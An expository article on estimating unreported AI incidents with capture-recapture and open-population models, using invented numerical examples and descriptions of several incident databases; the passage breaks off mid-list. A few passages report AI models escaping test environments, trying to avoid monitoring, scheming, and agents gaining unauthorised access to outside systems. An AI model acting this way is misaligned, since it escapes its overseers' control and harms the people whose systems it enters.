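# Estimating the true number of AI incidents with open-population capture-recapture and finite mixtures

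## How overlapping reports reveal unreported incidents

An AI incident database is a public record of events in which artificial intelligence systems did harm or nearly did, such as a fatal accident, a wrongful arrest, or a chatbot telling a student to die. The yearly number of entries depends on who was looking as well as on how much harm AI is doing, though people often read it as a measure of harm alone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that affect the count: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. A doubling of any one of these would explain a doubling of entries from one year to the next. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns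 that its source relies on media reports and probably undercounts incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise states that the incidents its monitor collects from news articles are probably only a subset of those worldwide. Neither estimates how many incidents are missing.

Capture-recapture methods are statistical methods that estimate how many incidents are missing from the records. They use the overlap between two or more records of the same population, made separately. If two databases that gather incidents in separate ways contain mostly the same ones, there are probably few others left to find. If they hardly overlap, each probably covers only a small share of a large total.

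The arithmetic comes from counting animals. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* traces it to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who estimated the number of plaice in a fjord in the 1890s. Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, also mentions Laplace's earlier, related estimate of the population of France from birth registers and Lincoln's later estimate of duck numbers in 1930. Researchers began applying the method to people in the 1940s, and have since applied it to disease registers and casualty lists. For example, *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* compares three lists of people killed during protests. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, count incidents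 rather than people, and estimate that the record they studied includes 53% to 72% of deadly incidents. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for AI incidents, so every worked AI example below is invented.

### Incidents, reports and captures

The unit to count is the incident, which is one event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, under a stated definition. A report is one document that describes an incident, such as a news article, court filing, social media post or database submission. The number of reports and the number of incidents can differ greatly. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

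A reporter is any person, outlet, organisation or database that can record an incident. Statisticians usually call it a list or a source. A capture occurs when a given reporter records an incident in a given period, and the probability of this is the incident's detectability. If a newspaper publishes ten articles about one crash in one month, they count as ten reports but one capture.

An incident's capture history is a row of ones and zeros that shows which databases recorded it. With two databases, A and B, an incident in both has the history 11, an incident only in A has 10, and an incident only in B has 01. Incidents that both databases missed have the history 00. Fewster points out in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* that no data set can list these missed incidents. The purpose of the method is to estimate how many there are.

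### From the overlap to the total

Suppose that N incidents took place, N being unknown. Database A captured n₁ of them, database B captured n₂, and m incidents appear in both. If the incidents in A are neither more nor less likely than the rest to turn up in B, then B amounts to a fair test of A's coverage. The share of B's incidents that A also holds should roughly equal the share of all incidents that A holds:

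m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. The estimated total number of incidents is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. Together the databases hold 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 560 in neither. The table shows these figures, with the estimates in italics.

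| | In database B | Not in database B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In database A | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not in database A | 140 | *560* | *700* |
| Total | 200 | *800* | *1,000* |

Each database's chance of capturing an incident shows more clearly where the 560 comes from. Database A holds 60 of B's 200 incidents, so its chance is about 0.3. Database B holds 60 of A's 300, so its chance is about 0.2. If the databases capture incidents independently, both miss an incident with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and 56% of the estimated 1,000 incidents is 560.

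Any such estimate is uncertain because chance affects which incidents each database captures. By the variance formula that Schwarz gives for capture histories, the estimate in the invented example has a standard error of about 97 and a 95% interval from roughly 830 to 1,210. The uncertainty depends mostly on m, the number of incidents the two databases share. If they had shared only 6, the estimate would have been 10,000, and one more match would have lowered it to about 8,600. With no matches, the formula for the estimate divides by zero. Chapman's standard correction replaces that formula with (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 and removes most of the bias that small overlaps cause. In the invented example it gives 991, a trivial change, because 60 matches are enough to keep that bias small.

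Real registers can have gaps as large as those in the invented registers. The French prevalence study *Alzheimer's disease* found 2,594 patients from one district in a national data bank and 3,824 in health insurance records, with 856 in both. The formula gives 11,588 patients, while the two sources together contained 5,562. The study's argument for independence is that no information passed between the sources. That rules out copying, but some patients may still be more visible to the whole health system than others.

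### Five assumptions and what happens when they fail

Fisheries biologists can design a study to help meet the assumptions of capture-recapture. In an example that Schwarz reworks, Knut Dahl clipped a fin from each of 109 trout in a small Norwegian lake and spread them around the water so that they would mix with the rest. A later catch of 177 trout included 57 with clipped fins, which gives an estimate of 338 trout in the lake. Schwarz remarks that virtually no real study satisfies every assumption. Nobody has this kind of control over how AI incidents are sampled. The databases contain whatever the press, the courts and volunteers happen to pick up, which makes each of the five assumptions harder to satisfy.

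The population has to be closed, meaning that it neither gains nor loses members between the captures. If it only loses incidents before database B starts work, and the losses are equally likely among those that A holds and those that it missed, the estimate still fits the population at A's date. If it only gains incidents, the estimate fits the population at B's date. If it both loses and gains incidents, the estimate is too high. Suppose that 1,000 incidents are reportable when A collects its reports, that 500 of them then become impossible to report, and that 500 new ones occur before B begins. With the same detectabilities as before, A captures 300 and B captures 200, but the expected overlap is only 30, so the estimate is 2,000 even though only 1,500 incidents were ever reportable. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* treats its population as closed because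 everyone in it had died. An AI incident can't be undone either, but it can become impossible for a reporter to discover.

The next assumption, equal detectability, is that every incident has the same chance of capture by a given reporter. It fails badly here, since a fatal crash makes news and a skewed credit score may never come to light. When the same incidents are easy for both databases to capture, the overlap m is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose half of 1,000 hypothetical incidents are five times as easy to capture as the other half, for both A and B. The databases can still hold 300 and 200 incidents, but they will share about 87, and the estimate drops to about 690. The estimate also excludes incidents that neither database could ever capture. Schwarz shows that uneven detectability is harmless when an incident's chance of capture by one reporter is unrelated to its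 chance of capture by the other, so he recommends different methods for the two samples. Two databases that both rely on news articles approximate this condition poorly.

The reporters must also be independent, so that capture by one does not change the chance of capture by the other. Suppose that B's editors look through A for leads, and the overlap in the invented example rises from 60 to 100 while both databases keep their size. The estimate then falls from 1,000 to 600. If the editors instead skip incidents that A has already covered, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same two errors and adds that checking two sources for dependence requires at least a third source.

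Two databases yield three counts (in both, only in A, only in B), and the formula uses all three to find three unknowns, N and the two detectabilities. It therefore fits any data perfectly, which leaves no data to test it against. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that every estimate of this type rests on some untestable assumption, however many lists it uses.

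The analyst must correctly recognise when two entries describe the same incident. A missed match reduces m and inflates the estimate. If the analyst overlooks 15 of the 60 matches in the invented example, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Wrongly joining two separate incidents increases m and lowers the estimate. Even a few oversights can matter. Schwarz describes a study in which survey teams examined 45,595 carcasses of spawned fish and found 279 tags. Other workers re-examined 8,462 carcasses that supposedly had no tag and found six tags. Correcting for tags missed at that rate lowered the estimate from about 247,000 fish to about 221,000.

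AI incidents have no tags, so their records have to be matched by title, date and description, and a matching rule that suits a catalogue can be wrong for an estimate. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to group records from three databases into incidents and told it to keep records separate when unsure. They reasoned that a missed merge leaves only a duplicate, while a wrong one erases an incident. In a capture-recapture estimate, this rule would push the total upwards.

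Finally, the reporters need a shared definition of an incident. This is easy when counting fish, because both samples identify a trout the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The definitions that Mengesha and colleagues compare differ on the events that are hardest to count. The AI Incident Database includes near harm and alleged harm, whereas the OECD requires that harm occurred and classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards.

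Combining lists that define incidents differently inflates the estimate. Suppose that 50 of B's 200 hypothetical incidents are near misses, which A excludes. Without them, the estimate is 300 × 150 / 60 = 750 incidents of actual harm, so the earlier estimate of 1,000 was a third too high for that definition. If A also includes events that B excludes, the estimate exceeds even the number of events that meet either definition, because each database contains entries that the other could never match.

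These errors can cancel, so two databases that copy from each other might still give the right total by chance if an analyst also matches their records carelessly. The 95% interval doesn't account for these errors. It covers only random variation in which incidents each database records, so it would be just as narrow around a badly wrong estimate.

### Closed and open populations

Statisticians can relax most of these assumptions, and their models fall into two families according to how they treat closure. A closed-population model assumes that membership is fixed for the whole study, so the only question about the population is its size. Every zero in a capture history then means that a member was present but missed.

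In an open population, members come and go, so a zero can mean that an animal was missed, had died or had not yet been born. Fewster gives the example of an animal with the history 1 0 1 1 1 followed by ten zeros. The animal was caught often at first, so ten misses in a row would be unlikely if it were still alive, and it has probably died. The exact time of death is unknown because some of the zeros may be misses from when it was still alive. Similarly, a long run of zeros before the first capture suggests that the animal had not yet been born.

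For AI incidents, birth is when an incident becomes available to report, and death is when it stops being available, perhaps because the evidence has disappeared or reporters have lost interest. An open model estimates birth and death rates along with how detectable incidents are. It needs captures from several successive periods to distinguish incidents that are no longer available from those that were available but missed. Unlike in a closed model, N is the size of the super-population, which includes every incident that was available to report at any time during the study, even if it was never captured.

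## How AI incidents enter databases and become capture histories

Analysts of AI incidents work from records that other people made for other purposes, so they have to decide afterwards what to treat as an incident, a reporter and a period. Those decisions determine what each 1 and 0 in a capture history means, and sensible choices depend on how incidents enter databases.

### Six stages from event to entry

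Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, an AI scribe in Australia, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, reportedly recorded a false claim that a patient had used psychedelic mushrooms. The broadcaster ABC covered the case in August 2026, and the AI Incident Database added it as Incident 1695 in September.

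The harm first has to be detectable, and a false line in a medical file could easily go unread. Somebody then has to attribute the harm to AI. The patient had agreed to an AI transcription, so she had reason to suspect the software as well as the doctor. A record of the harm also has to exist and survive, and it has to reach someone who will report it, in this case a journalist. A database can then capture the report, but only if its editors decide that the event is within their scope.

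Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases at these stages multiply. Hypothetically, an incident that passes each of the six filters with probability 0.7 has a 12% chance of reaching the database, while one that passes each with probability 0.9 has a 53% chance, more than four times as high. They expect the highest chance for sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer who complains loudly, and a lower chance for bias cases that go through the courts. They expect one of the lowest chances for a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern.

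The funnel also limits what the overlap between databases can reveal, because the databases share its early stages. Suppose that a fraction s of all N incidents gets as far as public disclosure, and that databases A and B then capture disclosed incidents independently, with probabilities a and b. The expected counts are n₁ = Nsa, n₂ = Nsb and m = Nsab, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

n₁ × n₂ / m = (Nsa × Nsb) / Nsab = Ns

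The estimate includes only disclosed incidents. If one incident in ten becomes public, an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to a true total of 10,000, but the databases would overlap just as much if there were only 1,000 incidents and all of them became public. A database that covers a different route to disclosure, such as users' own posts, therefore adds more information than another that draws on the same newspapers.

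### Incidents that only companies know about

Many incidents are detected but not disclosed. Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. Mills's unnamed sources said that many of the incidents had yet to become public. Public databases could not capture those incidents, even though the companies had recorded them.

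Adding these tens of thousands of events to an estimate of public incidents would be wrong, though. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, some were failed attempts, and most caused no known real-world harm. The number also depends on how much testing a company does. Mills's sources put the amount of testing at hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count.

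Many of these events would also fail the scope stage. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Under that rule, an event would usually not count if the agent's built-in safeguards stopped it.

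Some company incidents do become public. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists the intrusion by OpenAI models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with 12 reports. It also lists an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, with six reports, and the compromise of an internal chip-design server, with one. In an open-population model, such an incident enters the population when outsiders can first learn of it, which may be long after it happened.

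Companies have reasons to delay that moment. McGregor (2026) notes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written record of harm can become evidence against the company that made it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped companies and governments would contribute to a shared network of incident data, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as intended. Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports. Under the few reporting laws, reports mostly go to authorities and are not made public.

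### How four databases gather reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports. It held 1,460 incidents around May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and its incident ID numbers have since passed 1,800. Editors retire the ID numbers of duplicates, so the highest ID overstates the number of incidents. Totals for reports vary too. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the total at 6,173 in May, while the snapshot that Mengesha and colleagues analysed contained 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents. An analyst therefore needs to work from one dated copy of the database.

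By about the same time, 123 named contributors had sent the AIID 4,932 submissions. Anonymous contributors, whose number nobody knows, had sent another 934, which brought the total to 5,866. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but a few of them may have made most of the submissions. An analyst could check this using the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page, which has a leaderboard of top submitters and a calendar of submissions by person and day. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Some also run keyword searches or use language models and translation software to find cases in other languages.

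One person can greatly affect what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton, an AIID editor, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Modelling the arrival of new entries as the arrival of new incidents would be the same mistake.

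The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to identify incidents and hazards in news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, a small language model first discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. To merge related events, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM and uses a language model to check whether any of them belong together.

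Around May 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. In September the OECD site showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The methodology page gives the growth rate as about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, while the totals imply over 20. Mengesha and colleagues found no way to download more than 100 search results at a time, which makes a dated copy of the whole collection harder to obtain than for the AIID.

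AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a third repository of public reports. Judging by its name, it also covers controversies that involve no harm. Its records overlap with the AIID's partly because it has submitted incidents there.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, uses social media to find incidents that news-based databases are likely to miss. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as disregarding instructions. After scoring the evidence and removing duplicates, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. Disclosure takes few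 steps because the user who notices the behaviour also publishes it. The method misses incidents that users don't post on X, and many of the incidents it finds involve too little harm to qualify for the AIID or AIM.

Some apparent databases are copies of others. The incident tracker on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page, for example, builds on the AIID's reports, so its incidents overlap almost completely with the AIID's. Comparing the two would make it look as if hardly any incidents were missing.

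### What counts as one incident

The databases also divide events differently. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to treat a second outlet's article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response as further evidence about an existing incident. They classify a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a variant, which counts as a distinct incident. Their guide also allows separate entries for a campaign and for events within it, so an analyst who counts every entry may count some harm twice.

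Even with a careful rule, some cases are hard to classify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and it has no obvious start or end date. In the AIID's 2026 additions, editors counted the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users as one incident, but counted two sets of AI-generated airport videos, one supporting a Kosovo politician and the other opposing him, as separate incidents.

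The choice of unit can change a total by orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their search of AIM produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AIID produced 12 matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. When they counted conversations instead, they extrapolated from OpenAI's published figures and estimated about 4 million among US users that year, which no news-based database could list individually.

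Two databases should count incidents in the same unit before anyone compares them. In the invented example from the previous section, database A holds 300 incidents, B holds 200 and they share 60. Suppose that one of the shared incidents is a disinformation campaign, and that B replaces its single entry for the campaign with 21 entries for separate videos. B now holds 220 entries, but the number of matches is still 60, so this editorial decision alone raises the estimated total from 1,000 to 1,100.

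### Three ways to code the same reports

After choosing the unit, the analyst must decide what the columns of the capture history represent. They can be databases, the submitters or news outlets behind one database, or calendar periods. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist in February 2026. A local paper covers the accident that month, and a national paper covers it in August, when the cyclist sues. Two contributors, X and Y, each send one of these articles to the AIID. A television station also covers the accident, but nobody submits its report. AIM picks up the incident, but AIAAIC doesn't.

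| Columns | Capture history | What a zero can mean |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, AIM, AIAAIC | 110 | The database never received a report, rejected it as out of scope, or holds a record that the analyst failed to match |
| Contributors X, Y, Z | 110 | The contributor never noticed the incident, or noticed it and didn't submit it |
| Local paper, national paper, television station | 110 | The outlet never covered the incident, or nobody added its report |
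| First to fourth quarters of 2026 | 1010 | The incident was not yet reportable, had stopped being reportable, or was reportable but produced no new report |

Databases make natural reporters because each has its own procedure for finding incidents. But there are only a few of them, and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on substantially the same news sources. Some zeros in the capture histories also occur because an incident falls outside a database's coverage. The Observatory's 698 incidents come from six months, for example, so it could not have captured a robotaxi crash in 2023. A comparison should include only the dates and types of incident that every database covers, or the model will count these zeros as missed incidents and overestimate the total.

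Submitters and outlets supply many more columns, but most are nearly empty. Suppose there were 2,000 incidents and two contributors each submitted 40 of them at random. On average they would share 40 × 40 / 2,000 = 0.8 incidents, far too few for an estimate. The analyst can combine contributors into larger groups, for example by language or by whether they search actively. Anonymous contributors are a problem because nobody can tell whether two submissions came from one person or two.

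Outlets are easier to identify because the AIID records the publisher and publication date of each report. An outlet is also closer to the original observation than the person who forwarded its article. However, newspapers that print the same agency story did not discover the incident separately, so the analyst may need to count them as one reporter.

Calendar periods are the natural choice for an open-population model, and the quarters in the table could equally be months or years. In the history 1010, the second-quarter zero must be a miss, because the incident was still reportable in the third quarter. The final zero could mean either that the incident was missed or that it was no longer reportable.

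The analyst must also choose which date assigns a capture to a period. The AIID records when the incident happened, when each report was published and when the report entered the database. In September 2026, its front page showed a new entry about a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. The attached article dates from October 2022. The capture belongs in 2022 if it is defined as the article's publication, or in 2026 if it is defined as the AIID's discovery of the article. An analyst who mixes the two definitions will confuse the press's detection of incidents with the editors' work through old articles.

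The incident date is unsuitable as a capture date because it describes when the event happened. It can also be less exact than it looks, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event if they can, otherwise the date of the first harm, then that of a filing or first report, and finally the source's publication date.

### When one team handles every capture

A capture by any outlet or submitter reaches the data only through the AIID's editors, even though outlets and submitters look like separate reporters. The editors are a meta-observer, meaning that they compile what others reported. The team is also small, and McGregor's slides credit only Daniel Atherton under the editing team heading.

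Merging later articles into an existing incident prevents duplicate incidents, and each article the editors attach remains visible as a separate report. But editors don't need to attach every article about a well-documented event. Mengesha and colleagues' snapshot averages just under five reports per incident, while a widely covered event could easily have hundreds of articles written about it. A zero in an outlet's column therefore shows only that the AIID has no article from that outlet. Atherton and McGregor also prefer the earliest reliable source without a paywall, which will make subscription newspapers appear to cover fewer incidents than they do.

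These omissions do little damage if they are unrelated to what the database already holds. Suppose A and B are now news outlets, again with 300 and 200 captures and 60 in common. If editors attach a random half of each outlet's articles, the counts fall to 150 and 100, with 15 in common on average. The estimate is still 150 × 100 / 15 = 1,000, but with more random error.

The estimate becomes too high if an incident's first article makes a second less likely to be added to the database. Suppose that editors attach every first article but only half of the second ones, and that A and B are first equally often. Then 30 of the 60 shared incidents appear under only one outlet, and A and B each lose 15 captures. The counts fall to 285 and 185, with 30 in common, and the estimate rises to about 1,760 even though the outlets covered the same events as before.

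Discouraging duplicate submissions has the same effect earlier in the process. A second submission about a known incident is extra work for editors, but in capture-recapture it is a recapture, the only kind of observation that shows how thoroughly people are searching. Rejecting it discards that information. If every contributor checked the database first and submitted only what was missing, no two would ever share an incident and no estimate would be possible, however few incidents remained to be found.

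The AI Incident Database's guide invites additional reports on existing incidents, but a contributor who sees that an incident is already listed has less reason to submit it. The database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* page describes a neural network that compares a new report with existing incidents and returns the most similar one, which helps editors spot repeats quickly. For an estimate, the editors would need to keep each repeat submission with its sender and date, even if they didn't display it. These records would still omit the submissions that contributors decided not to make.

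### Matching records between databases

When the reporters are databases, the analyst has to find the incidents they share, and missing a fraction e of those incidents multiplies the estimate by 1 / (1 − e). In the invented example, missing 20% reduces the shared count from 60 to 48 and raises N from 1,000 to 1,250. The estimated number of incidents in neither database rises by a larger percentage, from 560 to 798.

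Duplicates within one database cause a similar error. AIM adds articles to an event only within a four-day window, so later coverage can become a separate entry. If B's 200 incidents appeared as 260 entries and the analyst matched only one entry for each of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would be 300 × 260 / 60 = 1,300. The analyst therefore must match AIM's entries with one another before comparing them with the AIID's.

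A looser rule finds more matches but joins some separate events. Atherton's list includes two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, one from Serve Robotics on 22 March 2026 and one from Coco on 24 March. A rule that compared only the city, month and type of accident would merge them. But a rule that required the same date would miss a true match whenever one database used the date of the event and the other used the date of the first report.

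Similarity software narrows the search but doesn't settle such cases, and nobody appears to have published error rates for matching between these databases. Two precautions are to check a sample of pairs by hand, including pairs the software rejected, and to calculate the estimate under both a strict and a loose matching rule. If the strict rule found 48 matches in the invented example and the loose one 70, the estimates would be 1,250 and about 860. That range shows how sensitive the estimate is to the matching rule, but the true number can lie outside it.

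Ordinary data cleaning can remove the overlap between databases altogether. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined records of child-related incidents from three of these databases and excluded duplicates. The final collection has 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These numbers add up to the total, so each incident counts towards only one database.

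Discarding duplicates suited the researchers' purpose, which was to study the kinds of harm that children suffer and the failures behind them. Capture-recapture also requires removing duplicates within each database, but it needs the duplicates between databases because those are the matches. The published counts leave every incident with only one 1 in its capture history, as if no two databases had recorded the same event. To restore the histories, the accompanying data would have to list every database that held each incident, including those whose copies the researchers discarded.

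The estimate depends heavily on how many duplicate records were discarded, which cannot be determined from the published counts. Suppose the researchers removed 60 AIID records because the OECD's monitor already had them. Before the removal, the AIID would have held 107 child-related incidents, 60 of them shared, and the estimate from the two databases would be 1,143 × 107 / 60, or about 2,040. If they had removed only 20, the estimate would be 1,143 × 67 / 20, or about 3,830.

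## The Jolly-Seber model for a changing population

When an analyst codes reports by quarter, a zero at either end of an incident's capture history may mean that the incident was reportable but missed, or that it was not reportable that quarter. The Jolly-Seber model estimates how often each explanation applies across the population, though it can't determine which one applies to a single incident. From this, it estimates how many incidents were reportable in each quarter and how many of them were new.

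The statisticians G. M. Jolly and G. A. F. Seber published the model separately in 1965, Jolly in *Explicit estimates from capture-recapture data with both death and immigration*. They developed it for animals, but it can apply to anything an observer can recognise again. Nichols and Pollock adapted it to extinct species and genera in *Estimating Taxonomic Diversity, Extinction Rates and Speciation Rates from Fossil Data*. A genus enters the population when it evolves and leaves when it dies out, and finding one of its fossils in a layer of rock counts as a capture.

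### When an incident enters and leaves

A robotaxi crash on a busy street becomes reportable, and so enters the population, within minutes. A wrongful arrest may enter months later, when a defence lawyer learns that the police relied on face recognition. The event is usually over long before the incident leaves the population, so the retention probability depends on how long evidence and interest last. An incident can leave while its victim is still suffering, because every outlet has stopped covering it.

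The period in which an incident is reportable resembles a bird's stop on a migration more than an animal's life. Matechou, Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian analysis of Jolly-Seber type models incorporating heterogeneity in arrival and departure*, studied sandpipers resting at a wetland in South Carolina. They defined retention as a bird's chance of staying until the next sampling occasion, and let it depend on how long the bird had already been there. The basic Jolly-Seber model gives every reportable incident the same retention probability, whatever its age. A model of incidents may also need to let retention vary with age, since many stories fade within weeks while one that reaches court can stay reportable for years.

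*Approaches for the direct estimation of λ, and demographic contributions to λ* (Nichols and Hines, 2002) lists six assumptions behind the model. In a given period, every incident is equally likely to be detected and equally likely to remain reportable until the next period. The analyst matches records without error, each sampling period is very short, and incidents that leave the population do not return. Finally, what happens to one incident is independent of what happens to the others, which is doubtful if incidents arrive in batches.

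The assumptions of short sampling periods and permanent departures fit AI incidents particularly poorly. Reports accumulate throughout a quarter, so if an incident becomes reportable on 25 March, reporters have only a week to capture it before the first quarter ends. Incidents can also come back. The delivery robot accident in the previous section had the quarterly history 1010 because a lawsuit returned it to the news. The second-quarter zero is a miss only if some outlet might have covered the accident that spring. Otherwise, the incident had left the population and the lawsuit brought it back, which the basic model doesn't allow.

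### From repeat captures to the number reportable

In a closed population, every previously captured incident remains available for recapture, so an analyst knows how many there are. In an open population, an unknown number of them have left. Jolly and Seber therefore estimate the number that remain, M, before estimating the whole population. The table defines the symbols for one quarter in the middle of a longer study. Its figures are invented, and the estimates are in italics.

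| Symbol | Meaning | Invented quarter |
|---|---|---|
| n | Incidents captured this quarter | 100 |
| m | Incidents captured this quarter and also in an earlier one | 40 |
| R | Incidents captured this quarter that remain open to later reports | 100 |
| r | Incidents counted in R that reporters capture again in a later quarter | 50 |
| z | Incidents captured both earlier and later, but not this quarter | 30 |
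| M | Previously captured incidents that are still reportable | *100* |
| N | All incidents reportable this quarter | *250* |

The previously captured incidents that are still reportable fall into two groups. Reporters captured m of them this quarter and missed the other M − m. Of the missed ones, z turned up again later. Reporters also captured R incidents this quarter, and r of those turned up again later. If missing an incident this quarter makes no difference to its future, the same share of both groups should reappear:

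z / (M − m) = r / R

Rearranging this gives the estimate of M:

M = m + R × z / r = 40 + 100 × 30 / 50 = 100

Half of the incidents captured this quarter reappeared later, so the 30 missed incidents that reappeared probably represent 60 missed incidents in all. Adding the 40 recaptured ones gives 100. Reporters therefore captured 40 of the 100 previously known incidents that they could have captured, and detectability is 0.4. If they were equally good at finding incidents that nobody had captured before, the 100 incidents they captured are 40% of all those reportable:

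N = n × M / m = 100 × 100 / 40 = 250

If reporters had captured 180 different incidents in earlier quarters, a closed model would treat all 180 as still reportable and estimate 100 × 180 / 40 = 450. The extra 200 would come entirely from counting incidents that were no longer reportable as ones reporters had missed.

In animal studies, R is smaller than n if some animals die in the trap. For incidents, R would be smaller than n if editors closed some entries to further reports. Otherwise R equals n.

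Retention and new entries require the next quarter's estimates. Immediately after the invented quarter, the analyst knows of M − m + R = 160 incidents that were reportable during it. Suppose that next quarter reporters capture 100 incidents, of which 40 are repeats and 50 will reappear later, and that z is now 40. The same formulas give M = 120 and N = 300. The retention probability, φ, is the share of the 160 that are still reportable:

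φ = M (next quarter) / (M − m + R) = 120 / 160 = 0.75

The number of new entries, B, is what remains of next quarter's population after subtracting the incidents retained from this one:

B = N (next quarter) − φ × (N − n + R) = 300 − 0.75 × 250 = 112.5

*Capture-Recapture Models* (Pollock, 1981) explains that retention can be estimated from repeat captures alone, but estimating the size of the population also requires comparing incidents new to the record with those already in it. Retention estimates can therefore be sound even when first captures are too haphazard to support an estimate of N.

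The number of reportable incidents grew by 20% in this example, from 250 to 300, but that doesn't mean AI did 20% more harm. Nichols and Hines show that the growth rate is the sum of retention and new entries per existing member, here 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2. If journalists followed old stories for longer, retention would rise and N would grow without any increase in new incidents. With 100 new entries every quarter, the population settles at 200 if retention is 0.5 and at 400 if it is 0.75. B therefore comes closer than N to measuring how often incidents happen, although it counts them when they become reportable rather than when they occur.

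The estimates depend heavily on repeat captures in different quarters. If 25 of the 100 incidents had reappeared later instead of 50, and nothing else had changed, M would have been 160 and N would have been 400. Several articles about an incident in the same quarter count as one capture, so an analyst may have thousands of reports but few incidents that reappear.

The results are also biased when some members of a population are easier to detect than others. Nichols and Pollock report that this makes the estimate of N too low and affects estimated retention less. If the members that are easiest to detect also stay longest, estimated retention is too high and the estimate of N is again too low. They suspected that fossils follow this pattern, because abundant groups of organisms leave more remains and are less likely to die out. AI incidents plausibly follow it too, because a death attracts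 more reporters than a billing error and keeps their attention longer.

In *Popan-6*, a paper on software for fitting these models, Arnason and Schwarz (2002) note that estimated growth rates are much more robust to unequal detectability than estimates of absolute numbers are. If the estimates of N for two quarters are both a third too low, the ratio between them is still right. The ratio will be wrong if the bias changes between the quarters, for example because reporters begin to cover a kind of incident they used to ignore.

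### One likelihood for the whole study

Jolly and Seber estimate new entries by subtraction, which can produce a negative number when the data are sparse. In 1996, Carl Schwarz and Neil Arnason rebuilt the model around the super-population. Each of its N members enters once, stays for some time and may be reported during that time. The best estimates of N and the other unknowns are the values that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed histories given those values.

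With three quarters, the unknowns besides N are:

- the entry probabilities b₀, b₁ and b₂, which are the shares of the super-population that first become available in the first, second and third quarters and so add up to 1
- the retention probabilities φ₁, from the first quarter to the second, and φ₂, from the second to the third
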